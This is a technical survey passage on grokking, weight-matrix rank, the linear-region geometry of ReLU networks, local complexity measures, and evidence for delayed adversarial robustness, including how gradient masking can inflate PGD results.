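Several researchers have noticed that a network's weight matrices become simpler around the time of grokking, and some have proposed that this causes grokking. The usual measure of simplicity is effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values after each is divided by their sum. A matrix with k equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of k.

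Mehendale and Chopra tested this on addition modulo 97 in a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues. All 29 transformers that grokked had memorised their training data within 250 steps, but their test accuracy only reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the input matrix in the transformer's fully connected block began to fall about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, though in 28 of the 29 runs test accuracy had already passed 10% by then. The rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether grokking came early or late. From step 4,000 onwards, effective rank fell by about 60% in transformers that grokked and by 15–23% in those that only memorised.

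They left out the first 4,000 steps because weight decay alone lowers the rank then. By step 4,000, it has reduced the starting weights to 2% of their original size. The transformer is therefore also unlikely to stay in the linear regime around its starting weights until it generalises. By step 6,500, the earliest onset, those weights would be at less than 0.2% of their original size.

To test for a causal role, they limited the rank from the start by writing a matrix as a product AB with a small inner dimension. This factorisation changes training even when it doesn't limit the rank, so they compared these runs with runs that used a product with the full inner dimension of 128.

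| Matrix | Inner dimension | Runs that grokked | Mean step at 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input matrix | 128 (no limit) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Input matrix | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Input matrix | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Input matrix | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Input matrix | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (no limit) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
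| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | none |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | none |

Limits on the embedding, the matrix that turns each symbol into a vector, stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. The final solution needs only about 8 directions of the embedding and 13 of the input matrix, so most of these limits still allowed it. A transformer may need the extra directions to find the solution, even though it can represent the solution without them. The averages include only runs that grokked. With five runs per setting, the differences between neighbouring rows are also unreliable; for example, the embedding did better with 24 dimensions than with 32.

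The comparison with a full-rank product matters most in their fully connected network, because without it low rank would have appeared to speed up grokking. Writing the first layer as a product, with no limit on rank, moved the onset of grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. Reducing the inner dimension to 64 then delayed it to step 2,450, and reducing it to 32 delayed it to step 4,133.

Evidence from hidden representations supports the opposite conclusion. In all ten runs in *Spectral Entropy Collapse*, the entropy of the last hidden layer fell below a threshold about 1,000 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) describes a method that makes the dimensionality of the representations collapse early. The dimensionality halved by about step 2,300, and grokking followed at about step 6,800.

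These results don't directly contradict those of Mehendale and Chopra. A network can concentrate its representations in a few directions without lowering the rank of its weight matrices to the same extent. Forcing a matrix to have low rank from the start also differs from encouraging simpler representations during training. Finally, a threshold crossed before accuracy reaches 99% may still be crossed after accuracy has begun to rise.

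Simpler representations aren't enough for grokking either, since *Spectral Entropy Collapse* reports that spectral entropy also fell in fully connected networks that never grokked. A network also doesn't have to become low-rank to generalise. Mehendale and Chopra's fully connected network, trained with squared error, needed about 122 of the 128 directions in its first layer to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values, both before and after it grokked.

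## How is the geometry of a network's function described and measured?

The neural tangent kernel describes how a network's output responds to changes in its weights, but robustness depends on how the output responds to changes in the input. A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes (shapes with flat sides) and computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each one. Researchers call these polytopes linear regions, and their arrangement is the network's functional geometry.

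### A network with seven regions

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and a score for each of two classes, A and B. Before the ReLU, the hidden neurons compute the values

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, h₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1,

which are their pre-activations. The class scores are

A = 4 ReLU(h₁) + 4 ReLU(h₃), B = 8 ReLU(h₂) + 1.

A neuron is active where its pre-activation is positive. Once we know which neurons are active, we can replace each ReLU with either its input or zero, and an affine function remains. If only neurons 1 and 3 are active, A = 4x₁ + 4(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 8x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 and B = 1. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and the three lines cut the plane into seven regions:

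| Active neurons | Score A | Score B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 4x₁ | 1 | 4x₁ − 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 8x₂ + 1 | −8x₂ − 1 |
| 1, 2 | 4x₁ | 8x₂ + 1 | 4x₁ − 8x₂ − 1 |
| 1, 3 | 8x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 | 1 | 8x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 |
| 2, 3 | 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 | 8x₂ + 1 | 4x₁ − 4x₂ − 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 8x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 | 8x₂ + 1 | 8x₁ − 4x₂ − 5 |

Three neurons could have eight on–off patterns, but neuron 3 can't be active alone because x₁ + x₂ can't exceed 1 when neither input is positive.

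Any ReLU network divides its input space into regions. On each region, f(x) = Jx + c, where c is a constant vector and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input. A function made of polynomial pieces is a spline, so this description is called the spline view of a network.

### Deeper layers and region counts

The inputs to a second hidden layer are already piecewise affine, so the boundary of a second-layer neuron bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) note that such a "bent hyperplane" can cross itself or consist of separate parts.

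Suppose we add a second-layer neuron with pre-activation A − B to the example. Its boundary follows the line x₁ = 0.25 up to (0.25, 0), continues to (0.75, 0.25), and then rises with a slope of 2. This bent line splits three of the seven regions in two, making ten. The two class scores are equal along it, so it is also the decision boundary of the original network.

In high dimensions the number of regions is enormous. A first layer of 200 neurons acting on 784-pixel images can produce all 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) on–off patterns. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no fast general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

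They also identify six definitions of a linear region, which can give different counts. One of their example networks, with six hidden neurons, has seven regions if every activation pattern counts, five if we leave out patterns that occur only along a line, and three if we merge neighbouring regions with the same affine function.

The number of neighbours is easier to bound. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, the average number of neighbours per region is at most twice the number of network inputs, whatever the width and depth. In the seven-region example, the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, and the bound is 4. For MNIST images, the bound is 1,568.

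In the linear regime, each neuron's weights barely change, so the region boundary it creates barely moves. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) shows that in shallow networks trained in this regime, the density of boundaries near the data stays close to its initial value. In the feature-learning regime, the boundaries can move a long way.

### Counting boundaries near an input

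Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, introduced a quick way to estimate how many boundaries pass close to an input x, which they call local complexity:

1. Choose a radius r and draw P random directions v, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another.
2. Form the 2P points x + rv and x − rv. These are the corners of a small neighbourhood of x.
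3. Compute the pre-activations of the first layer at every corner, and count the neurons whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others.
4. Apply the activation function, pass the results to the next layer and count again.
5. Add up the counts of all the layers.

The measurement usually uses P = 25 and r = 0.005, and the result is averaged over about 1,000 inputs or more. For 1,000 images and ResNet18, a common image network, it took about 28 seconds on one graphics card.

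Here is the calculation for the small network with the extra second-layer neuron, at x = (0.9, 0.15) with r = 0.3 and the two coordinate axes as directions:

| Corner | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.15) | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| (0.6, 0.15) | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| (0.9, 0.45) | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, −0.15) | 0.9 | −0.15 | −0.25 | 2.6 |

Neurons 2 and 3 change sign, so the first layer contributes 2. The second-layer neuron is positive at every corner and contributes 0, so the local complexity is 2.

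The correct count for this neighbourhood is 3. At (0.75, 0.3), midway between the second and third corners, A − B is −0.2, so the bent boundary enters the neighbourhood between those corners. If we rotate the two directions by 45 degrees, one corner lands near (0.69, 0.36), where A − B is about −0.95, and the algorithm gives 3.

This error can't occur in the first layer, because a flat boundary that cuts through the neighbourhood must separate some of its corners. The count is an approximation from the second layer on.

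Patel and Montúfar use the name "local complexity" for a different quantity. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the biases and calculate the expected density of boundaries at x. Each neuron that can affect the output contributes roughly the length of its gradient times the Gaussian density at its pre-activation. In the example, with σ = 0.1, neuron 3 contributes about 5.0, neuron 2 about 1.3 and neuron 1 almost nothing. Boundaries closer to x therefore count for more, whereas the algorithm of Humayun and colleagues counts each boundary fully or not at all.

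### Exact regions on a slice

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives a method for computing the regions exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The slice is typically a polygon in the plane through three training images.

Each first-layer boundary crosses the plane in a straight line. SplineCam computes all the intersections of these lines with one another and with the polygon's edges, and then searches the resulting network of edges for closed loops, which outline the regions. Within one region, the output of the first layer is affine, Jx + c. A second-layer neuron with weights w and bias b therefore switches along

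w · (Jx + c) + b = 0,

which is again a straight line on the slice. SplineCam cuts each region along these lines and repeats the process for every layer. In the example, the second-layer boundary is 4x₁ − 1 = 0 where only neuron 1 is active, and 4x₁ − 8x₂ − 1 = 0 where neurons 1 and 2 are. Applying the same step to the output layer gives the decision boundary.

For a network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 neurons, SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. It took about seven minutes to find roughly 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters.

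A two-dimensional slice through input space can make boundaries look further away than they are, because the nearest point of a boundary usually lies off the slice. For a random plane in 784 dimensions, the projection of a neuron's weight vector onto the plane has only about √(2/784), or 5%, of the vector's length, so the neuron's boundary appears about 20 times too far away. This factor will differ for planes through training images, which aren't random.

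Humayun and colleagues suggest that one slice per image may be enough to describe the size of the regions around that image. They cut 20 slices in random directions through each of five images. The average region area varied about a tenth as much between slices as individual areas did within a slice. This is weak evidence, because an average over many regions always varies less than single regions do. *SplineCam* is limited to two dimensions, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to more dimensions as future work.

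### How reliable is local complexity?

The choice of r matters most. The algorithm counts a first-layer neuron with weights w and pre-activation h if r times the largest |w · v| over the sampled directions v exceeds |h|. For 25 random directions in 784 dimensions, this maximum is typically about 8% of the length of w, so with r = 0.005 the algorithm detects only boundaries within about 0.0004 of the image. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.03 can move the image by 0.03 × √784 = 0.84, so local complexity describes a far smaller neighbourhood than an attack can reach.

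The choice of P matters less. In a random network with 18 layers of 100 neurons, Humayun and colleagues found that the count rises with P and then levels off. Settings differ between experiments, so only trends within one set-up are comparable. Humayun and colleagues used r = 0.0001 for ResNet18 on Imagenette, a small set of photographs, while *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used P = 12 with r = 0.005 or 0.001.

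Another concern is that each layer deforms the neighbourhood before passing it on. Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They treated the corners as a graph that links every pair except opposite ones, and computed each corner's eccentricity, its greatest shortest-path distance to any other corner. The average eccentricity over neighbourhoods of 1,000 training images changed little with depth for r up to 0.014, but grew almost exponentially for larger r.

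This supports choosing a small radius, but it mainly measures stretching. A purely linear layer could stretch the neighbourhood enormously and the counts would still be exact. Bending caused the missed boundary in the small network.

Humayun and colleagues also compared local complexity with known answers:

- In a 50-layer linear network without biases, every boundary passes through the origin, and the algorithm counted all of them there, even with P = 2. But opposite corners have exactly opposite pre-activations in such a network, so the algorithm could not have failed.
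- On a problem with two inputs, they computed local complexity on a 300 × 300 grid. With a small r, the high values traced the exact boundaries from SplineCam. With a large r, they gave a blurred picture of where boundaries were dense.
- They trained a three-layer network on MNIST and compared the two methods at 500 training images and 20 points in training. Both curves fell, rose and fell again.

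The MNIST comparison is the most relevant because local complexity is mostly used to follow a network through training. SplineCam counted regions on a slice and the algorithm counted boundaries in 25 dimensions, so the comparison shows only that their trends agree.

Even an exact count of regions may be a poor guide to how curved the function is, because neighbouring regions can have almost the same affine function. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) finds that the density of regions keeps growing with the size of the network, which makes it a poor measure of a trained network's complexity. The count also depends on architecture. On the same slice of MNIST, Humayun and colleagues found 318 regions for a fully connected network and 8,814 for a convolutional one with slightly fewer parameters.

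### Smooth activations

Transformers often use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *λ-GELU* (2026) describes such functions as the input times a smooth gate that approximates an on–off decision. A GELU network has no exact linear regions, but the algorithm still runs because it only checks signs.

A sign change in a neuron's pre-activation z means less for GELU than for ReLU, because GELU's slope changes gradually, from about −0.13 at z = −1.4 to 1.13 at z = 1.4. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, the gate moves only from 0.46 to 0.54. Counting sign changes also misses a neuron whose pre-activation stays near 0.5 throughout the neighbourhood, although the function is curved there. If typical pre-activations are much larger than 1, GELU behaves almost like ReLU and the count can be interpreted as usual.

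Affine pieces can approximate any continuous function, so Fahradyan and colleagues argue that the spline view holds approximately for smooth activations. However, those pieces need not meet where a pre-activation is zero. For GELU networks, local complexity is best interpreted as the number of neurons near the middle of their switching range.

### The distance to the decision boundary

Inside one region, we can calculate exactly how far an input is from a change of class. Let J_A and J_B be the rows of the Jacobian for the two classes, and let m be the margin, the score of the predicted class A minus that of class B. Moving the input by δ changes the margin by (J_A − J_B) · δ. For a given length of δ, the margin falls fastest when δ points directly against J_A − J_B, and it reaches zero at the distance

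m / ‖J_A − J_B‖.

With more than two classes, the relevant distance is the smallest of these distances over the other classes. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) also gives the formula for other kinds of attack. If the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of J_A − J_B.

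At the point (0.75, −1) in the small network, only neuron 1 is active. The margin is 4 × 0.75 − 1 = 2, and the difference between the rows is (4, 0), which has norm 4. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore 2/4 = 0.5. This value is exact because the nearest edge of the region is farther away, at 0.75.

The point (0.75, −0.2) is in the same region and has the same margin and norm, so the formula again gives 0.5. But the region ends 0.2 from this point, at x₂ = 0, where neuron 2 switches on. Beyond there, the difference between the rows is (4, −8), with a norm of about 8.9, and the margin can fall faster. The nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.57, 0.16), only 0.40 away. The region guarantees only that no perturbation smaller than 0.2 changes the class.

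The formula can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the region ends at 0.2 on the direct path to the decision boundary. The margin there is 2 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.2. The class then changes at 0.3 if the slope along the path rises to 12, but not until 1.4 if the slope drops to 1.

Croce and colleagues proved in general that if the decision boundary is nearer than the edge of the region, its distance is the exact size of the smallest successful perturbation. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a lower bound. In normally trained networks the regions are so small that this bound is useless, so they added a training penalty that pushes both the edges and the decision boundary away from the training points. They could then calculate the smallest perturbation exactly for some test points, including up to 99% of those in one dataset.

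Margin divided by slope can be a good estimate across several regions, though it carries no guarantee. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tests it on 200 inputs that two related classifiers label differently. The estimate was typically accurate, and more so in larger networks. Because these inputs lie between the two classifiers' decision boundaries, the test is weaker evidence for inputs far from any boundary.

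A network can be robust at an input even when the region around it is small. For example, the input (−1, 0.01) is 0.01 from the nearest edge of its region but 1.25 from the nearest input of the other class.

The density of boundaries gives only indirect information about slopes. Patel and Montúfar prove that low local complexity, by their definition, limits the network's average slope, but the limit also depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change. For example, multiplying the output weights by 10 makes the slope 10 times larger without moving any hidden neuron's boundary. If the output has no bias, the margin also becomes 10 times larger, so the distance to the decision boundary stays the same.

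A large region around an input means that the network is affine over a large neighbourhood, but robustness also requires a margin that is large relative to the slope. The linear classifier on 784 pixels described earlier has a single region covering the whole input space, yet small perturbations can easily change its prediction if it has even small weights on the uninformative pixels.

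## Do networks become robust long after they generalise?

In several kinds of network, adversarial accuracy rises long after clean test accuracy has levelled off. Humayun and colleagues reported this effect, which they called delayed robustness, in the paper that introduced their measure of local complexity. Two other groups have since observed a similar late rise. But batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, removes the effect or greatly delays it. The most striking result may also be partly due to a weak attack.

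### The experiments

After each training step, Humayun and colleagues used PGD to attack their networks with new adversarial examples made from the test set. They capped the change to each pixel at ε and tested six values of ε from 0.03 to 0.20. PGD took 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets, and each step moved every pixel by 0.0156.

| Network | Task | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four layers, 200 units wide | 1,000 MNIST digits | 0.01 |
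| Convolutional, with five convolutional and two linear layers | CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 | 0 |
| ResNet18, narrow version (width 16) | CIFAR10 | 0 |
| ResNet18, standard version | Imagenette | 0 |
| GPT-style transformer with 12 layers | Predicting the next character in Shakespeare | 0 |

All of these networks started from ordinary random weights and used the Adam optimiser without batch normalisation. The attack on the language model changed the vectors that represent the characters, since text has no pixels.

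In the best-known run, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, adversarial accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost equalled clean test accuracy by 200,000 steps. If each batch had 256 images, 200,000 steps would be about 1,000 passes through the training set. Adversarial accuracy also began to rise after about 10,000 steps in the MNIST run, which used 1,000 training images in batches of 200. By then the network had seen each image about 2,000 times.

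The results at the two largest values of ε, 0.16 and 0.20, are less informative outside MNIST. Ten steps of 0.0156 can change a pixel by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the original image can't reach either limit, and the results may overstate the network's robustness.

### Three phases of local complexity

Humayun and colleagues also measured local complexity, which counts the neuron boundaries close to an input, around training images, test images and random points. It went through three phases:

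1. **First descent.** Local complexity falls soon after training starts. This phase depends on the architecture and the starting weights, and it was missing in MNIST networks whose starting weights were eight times their usual size.
2. **Ascent.** Local complexity rises around training and test images, generally until the network fits its training data. On MNIST it can rise further around training images than around test images, so boundaries crowd around the examples that the network is fitting. In convolutional networks on CIFAR10, the two curves were almost the same.
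3. **Second descent.** Local complexity falls around both kinds of image. On MNIST, it can end up lower around the training images than around the test images.

In the MNIST run, the second descent began at about the same time as the rise in adversarial accuracy. Humayun and colleagues write that the second descent always came before delayed generalisation or delayed robustness. In the language model it began before clean test accuracy had peaked, so it can start before a network has finished generalising. It continued while adversarial accuracy rose.

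The result can also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. In the shallowest MNIST network, the second descent appeared with a large radius but not with a small one. Some boundaries had apparently stayed very close to the training images.

### Where the boundaries go

During the second descent on MNIST, local complexity also fell around random points, so the boundaries had to be gathering somewhere the measurements didn't cover. To find them, Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to compute the exact regions on a flat slice through three training images. They found that many boundaries had gathered near the decision boundary, leaving larger regions around the images, and called this process region migration.

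They also counted regions in four windows of equal area at step 95,381 of an MNIST run with enlarged starting weights. The two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while the two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018.

On average, the windows near the decision boundary had 3.2 times as many regions. They may have had only about 1.8 times as many neuron boundaries, because the number of regions grows roughly as the square of the number of neuron boundaries when these all cross one another. The counts also come from a single moment in training, so they cannot show that the neuron boundaries moved there. The evidence for movement is the series of SplineCam images from different steps and the fall in local complexity around the data.

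Deeper layers take part in region migration more than shallow ones. Humayun and colleagues explain that neurons in deeper layers can have more localised boundaries because the earlier layers have already divided up the input space. A first-layer neuron's boundary is flat and spans the whole input space, so it can't follow a curved decision boundary.

In the run with enlarged starting weights, adversarial accuracy rose and fell periodically, and the boundaries were more concentrated around the decision boundary at each peak. These repeated peaks are better evidence that the two are connected than a single late rise would be, since many quantities change once late in training. The oscillation also means that a network's measured robustness depends on when training stops.

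### From region migration to robustness

Humayun and colleagues argue that region migration causes the late robustness. A classifier's answer has to change only at the decision boundary, so it makes sense for a network to bend there and be nearly linear elsewhere. Earlier work had linked robustness to functions that are nearly linear around the data. When the bends move away from the training images, the network becomes linear over a larger neighbourhood of each image, so small perturbations should have a more predictable and limited effect.

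They observed that, late in training, local complexity falls, boundaries gather near the decision boundary, and adversarial accuracy rises. They inferred that the first two changes cause the third, but they didn't test this by moving the boundaries directly while holding everything else fixed. They also say they don't know why boundaries first gather around the data and later leave it.

There is also a gap in the geometry, because robustness depends on how far an input is from the decision boundary. Take a network with one input x and two training points, x = −1 in class A and x = 1 in class B. It predicts B when its score is positive. Here are three functions that fit both points exactly:

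| Score | Bends at | Score is zero at | Smallest change that causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x everywhere | None | 0 | 1 |
| −1 up to x = −0.1, then a straight rise to 1 at x = 0.1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 up to x = 0.8, then a straight rise to 1 at x = 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

With a radius of 0.005, local complexity is zero at both training points for all three functions. In the last two, all the bends are next to the decision boundary, as they would be after region migration. But one of these two is more than six times as robust as the other, and the function with no bends matches the more robust one.

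Region migration can therefore make a network more robust only if the decision boundary also moves away from the data, or was already far enough away. The two-dimensional SplineCam slices can't show whether the boundary is far enough away, because in high dimensions it can be close to an image in a direction outside the slice. Local complexity can't show this either, because it covers a much smaller neighbourhood than the attacks do.

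Patel and Montúfar point to a possible connection by noting that networks whose local complexity drops tend to become nearly constant within each class. A nearly constant score has a small slope, and if the slope stays small over a long enough path, the decision boundary is far away. The small slope would then explain the robustness, and the movement of the regions would be a visible sign of that slope.

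### What speeds up or delays the effect

Humayun and colleagues changed one setting at a time and recorded whether delayed robustness came earlier or later:

| Change | Network and data | Delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | GPT-style, Shakespeare | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
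| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR10 | Earlier |
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR10 | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet18 and convolutional network, CIFAR10 | Much later or never |

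Larger networks became robust sooner. The ascent in local complexity around training images reached a higher peak as the width grew from 20 to 1,000 units, but the peak was lower at 2,000. Humayun and colleagues suggest that very wide networks don't need so many boundaries close to the training data.

They attribute the effect of batch size to noise, because larger batches give a more accurate gradient. But a step with 512 images processes eight times as much data as a step with 64. Unless the larger batch cuts the number of steps to an eighth or less, the network needs more passes through the data to become robust, even though it takes fewer steps.

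Delayed robustness came earlier with more correctly labelled data and later with more randomly labelled data. With random labels the network has to memorise every image, and the ascent lasts longer. Region migration still follows, even though random labels give the network no rule to generalise. The boundaries can therefore move away from the training data without any improvement on the test set, which limits what region migration can explain.

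The results are inconsistent on whether weight decay delays or hastens the effect. Humayun and colleagues list it as delaying the effect in their summary table. In the main text they write that it can delay or hasten region migration, depending on its strength, and in an appendix that it delays or removes the second descent. They also describe the experiment as using a convolutional network on CIFAR10 in the text, but a fully connected network on MNIST in the figure's caption. Patel and Montúfar, who define local complexity differently, found that it dropped earlier with more weight decay. In delayed generalisation, by contrast, more weight decay usually makes the network generalise sooner.

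### Batch normalisation and the word "always"

Batch normalisation takes each neuron's pre-activation, subtracts its average over the batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Humayun and colleagues give a geometric reason why this should interfere with region migration.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activations on four images are 2, 3, 6 and 9. They are all positive, so the images all lie on the same side of the neuron's boundary. Batch normalisation subtracts the average, 5, which leaves −3, −2, 1 and 4, and the boundary now passes between the images. These values are proportional to the images' distances from the boundary, and the sum of their squares falls from 130 to 30, the smallest that any shift can make it. Batch normalisation thus pulls each boundary as close to the data as its direction allows, whereas region migration requires the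 boundaries to move away. The learned shift can partly undo this, so batch normalisation tends to hinder migration but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation after every convolution in their CIFAR10 network and changed nothing else. Local complexity was higher, its first descent disappeared, and its later fall was smaller. Adversarial accuracy no longer rose late in training. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept increasing and they saw no sign of region migration.

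These results conflict with the word "always" in the paper's title. In an appendix, Humayun and colleagues say that nearly all modern, high-performing networks use batch normalisation. According to *Training Neural Networks to Grok* in Communications of the ACM, grokking occurred in all of the team's tests with adversarial examples, but this claim omits the tests with batch normalisation.

Layer normalisation, which transformers use, seems compatible with delayed robustness. Fahradyan and colleagues kept it in their transformers and still observed the effect. Layer normalisation averages over the values within a single input instead of over a batch, so it doesn't place each neuron's boundary in the middle of the data.

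Delayed generalisation isn't universal either. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division, with ten random starts for each combination of model size and modulus. The smaller models that learned the task generalised without delay. For the moduli 197 and 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in every one of its ten runs.

### How large outputs can defeat an attack

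PGD can fail when a network's gradients contain little usable information, a problem known as gradient masking, and the network then appears more robust than it is.

PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the gradient of that loss with respect to the image is

−(1 − p)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂),

where z₁ is the output for the right class, z₂ is the output for the wrong one, and p is the predicted probability of the right class. The factor 1 − p shrinks exponentially as the difference between the outputs grows. It is about 0.007 for a difference of 5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a difference of 20.

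Rounding can stop PGD, just as it causes softmax collapse. Under a per-pixel limit, a small gradient alone doesn't stop the attack, which uses only the sign of each entry. Once p rounds to 1, the gradient loses the term that lowers the right output. It keeps the term that raises the wrong one until the difference between the outputs reaches roughly 90 to 100. Beyond that, the whole gradient rounds to zero and PGD leaves the image where it started.

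The earlier linear classifier on 784 pixels illustrates the result. With a weight of 0.05 on each uninformative pixel, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can change every prediction, so the true adversarial accuracy is zero. If we multiply the classifier's output by 200, its predictions and the perturbations that change them stay the same. But the computer now rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD would give an adversarial accuracy of 100%.

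Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR10 network. The network classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. An improved version of PGD that raised the cross-entropy loss left 79.7% correct at ε = 0.031, but AutoAttack left only 40.2%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made ordinary PGD much more effective.

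Their solution, which AutoAttack includes, is a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs. For a correctly classified image it is

−(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are now the three largest outputs in decreasing order. Outputs of 30, 10 and 0 give −0.67, and so do outputs of 300, 100 and 0. AutoAttack's search for the smallest successful perturbation uses the gradients of differences between outputs, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the outputs doesn't affect it.

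### How much of the late robustness is real?

Delayed robustness is especially open to this objection because the network's outputs also grow large late in training. Prieto and colleagues traced softmax collapse to this growth in networks trained without weight decay. Their evidence comes from small networks on grokking tasks, but the ResNet18 run on CIFAR10 also used cross-entropy loss, no weight decay and very long training. PGD could weaken as the outputs grow, and measured adversarial accuracy would then rise late even if the network's true robustness never changed.

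The size of the reported effect is another reason for doubt. The best of the CIFAR10 defences that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 was trained on adversarial examples and extra data, and its accuracy fell from 89.7% on clean images to 59.5% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The ResNet18 had no such training, yet its adversarial accuracy nearly matched its clean accuracy. The smallest ε that Humayun and colleagues list is 0.03, which is almost the same limit if their pixel values run from 0 to 1. In that case, an ordinary network nearly eliminated a gap that was still 30 percentage points in the best specialised defence.

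Large outputs can't explain every case. The MNIST networks were trained with a little weight decay and with squared error, which penalises outputs that go beyond their targets of 0 and 1. Nothing in this training pushed the outputs to grow without limit, but the networks' adversarial accuracy still rose late.

Humayun and colleagues also include a figure in which accuracy under AutoAttack increases during training, which is good evidence that the rise in that run isn't just a failure of PGD. But they describe the run as one with delayed generalisation, so its clean test accuracy was rising at the same time. Because adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, we should expect some increase when a network goes from misclassifying most test images to classifying them correctly. Delayed robustness in the stricter sense requires a rise after clean accuracy has levelled off. The figure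 also isn't evidence about the ResNet18 run, although Humayun and colleagues take it as evidence that delayed robustness is universal.

Simple checks could settle the matter for a particular network. One is to divide its outputs by 10, 100 and 1,000 before running PGD, as Croce and Hein did. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) lists others. An attack that can change the image without limit should reduce accuracy to 0%, and a stronger attack shouldn't reduce accuracy much further than a reasonable one does.

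### Replications and failures

The most useful replication is by Fahradyan and colleagues. They used AutoAttack throughout to rule out gradient masking. They trained a fully connected network with residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) on MNIST, a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR10, a larger vision transformer on Imagenette, and a GPT-style model on Shakespeare. In each case, adversarial accuracy rose as local complexity fell late in training. The ResNet18 result matters most because it uses the same architecture and dataset as the best-known run of Humayun and colleagues.

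But their attacks on CIFAR10 and Imagenette used ε = 0.0025, a twelfth of the smallest value in the original experiments. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Their version of AutoAttack was also lighter than the standard one. It ran the gradient-based attacks for 10 steps instead of 100, though with several restarts, and used 2,000 random-search queries instead of 5,000. It still changed about 60% of the fully trained vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR10. The replication is therefore evidence that robustness to very small perturbations improves late in training, but it does not show whether a network can become almost fully robust at ε = 0.03 without special training.

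Fahradyan and colleagues' training settings are less independent of the original work than their attack is. They closely followed the original choices, using the Adam optimiser and a weight decay of 0.01 for the fully connected network and zero for the others. They left batch normalisation out of the ResNet18 because Humayun and colleagues had found that it removes the effect. Humayun and colleagues report observing region migration with Adam and leave plain stochastic gradient descent for future work.

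Patel and Montúfar also ran similar experiments and found that local complexity dropped and adversarial robustness improved late in training. Their measure of local complexity doesn't count sign changes, so the late drop isn't an artefact of the counting algorithm.

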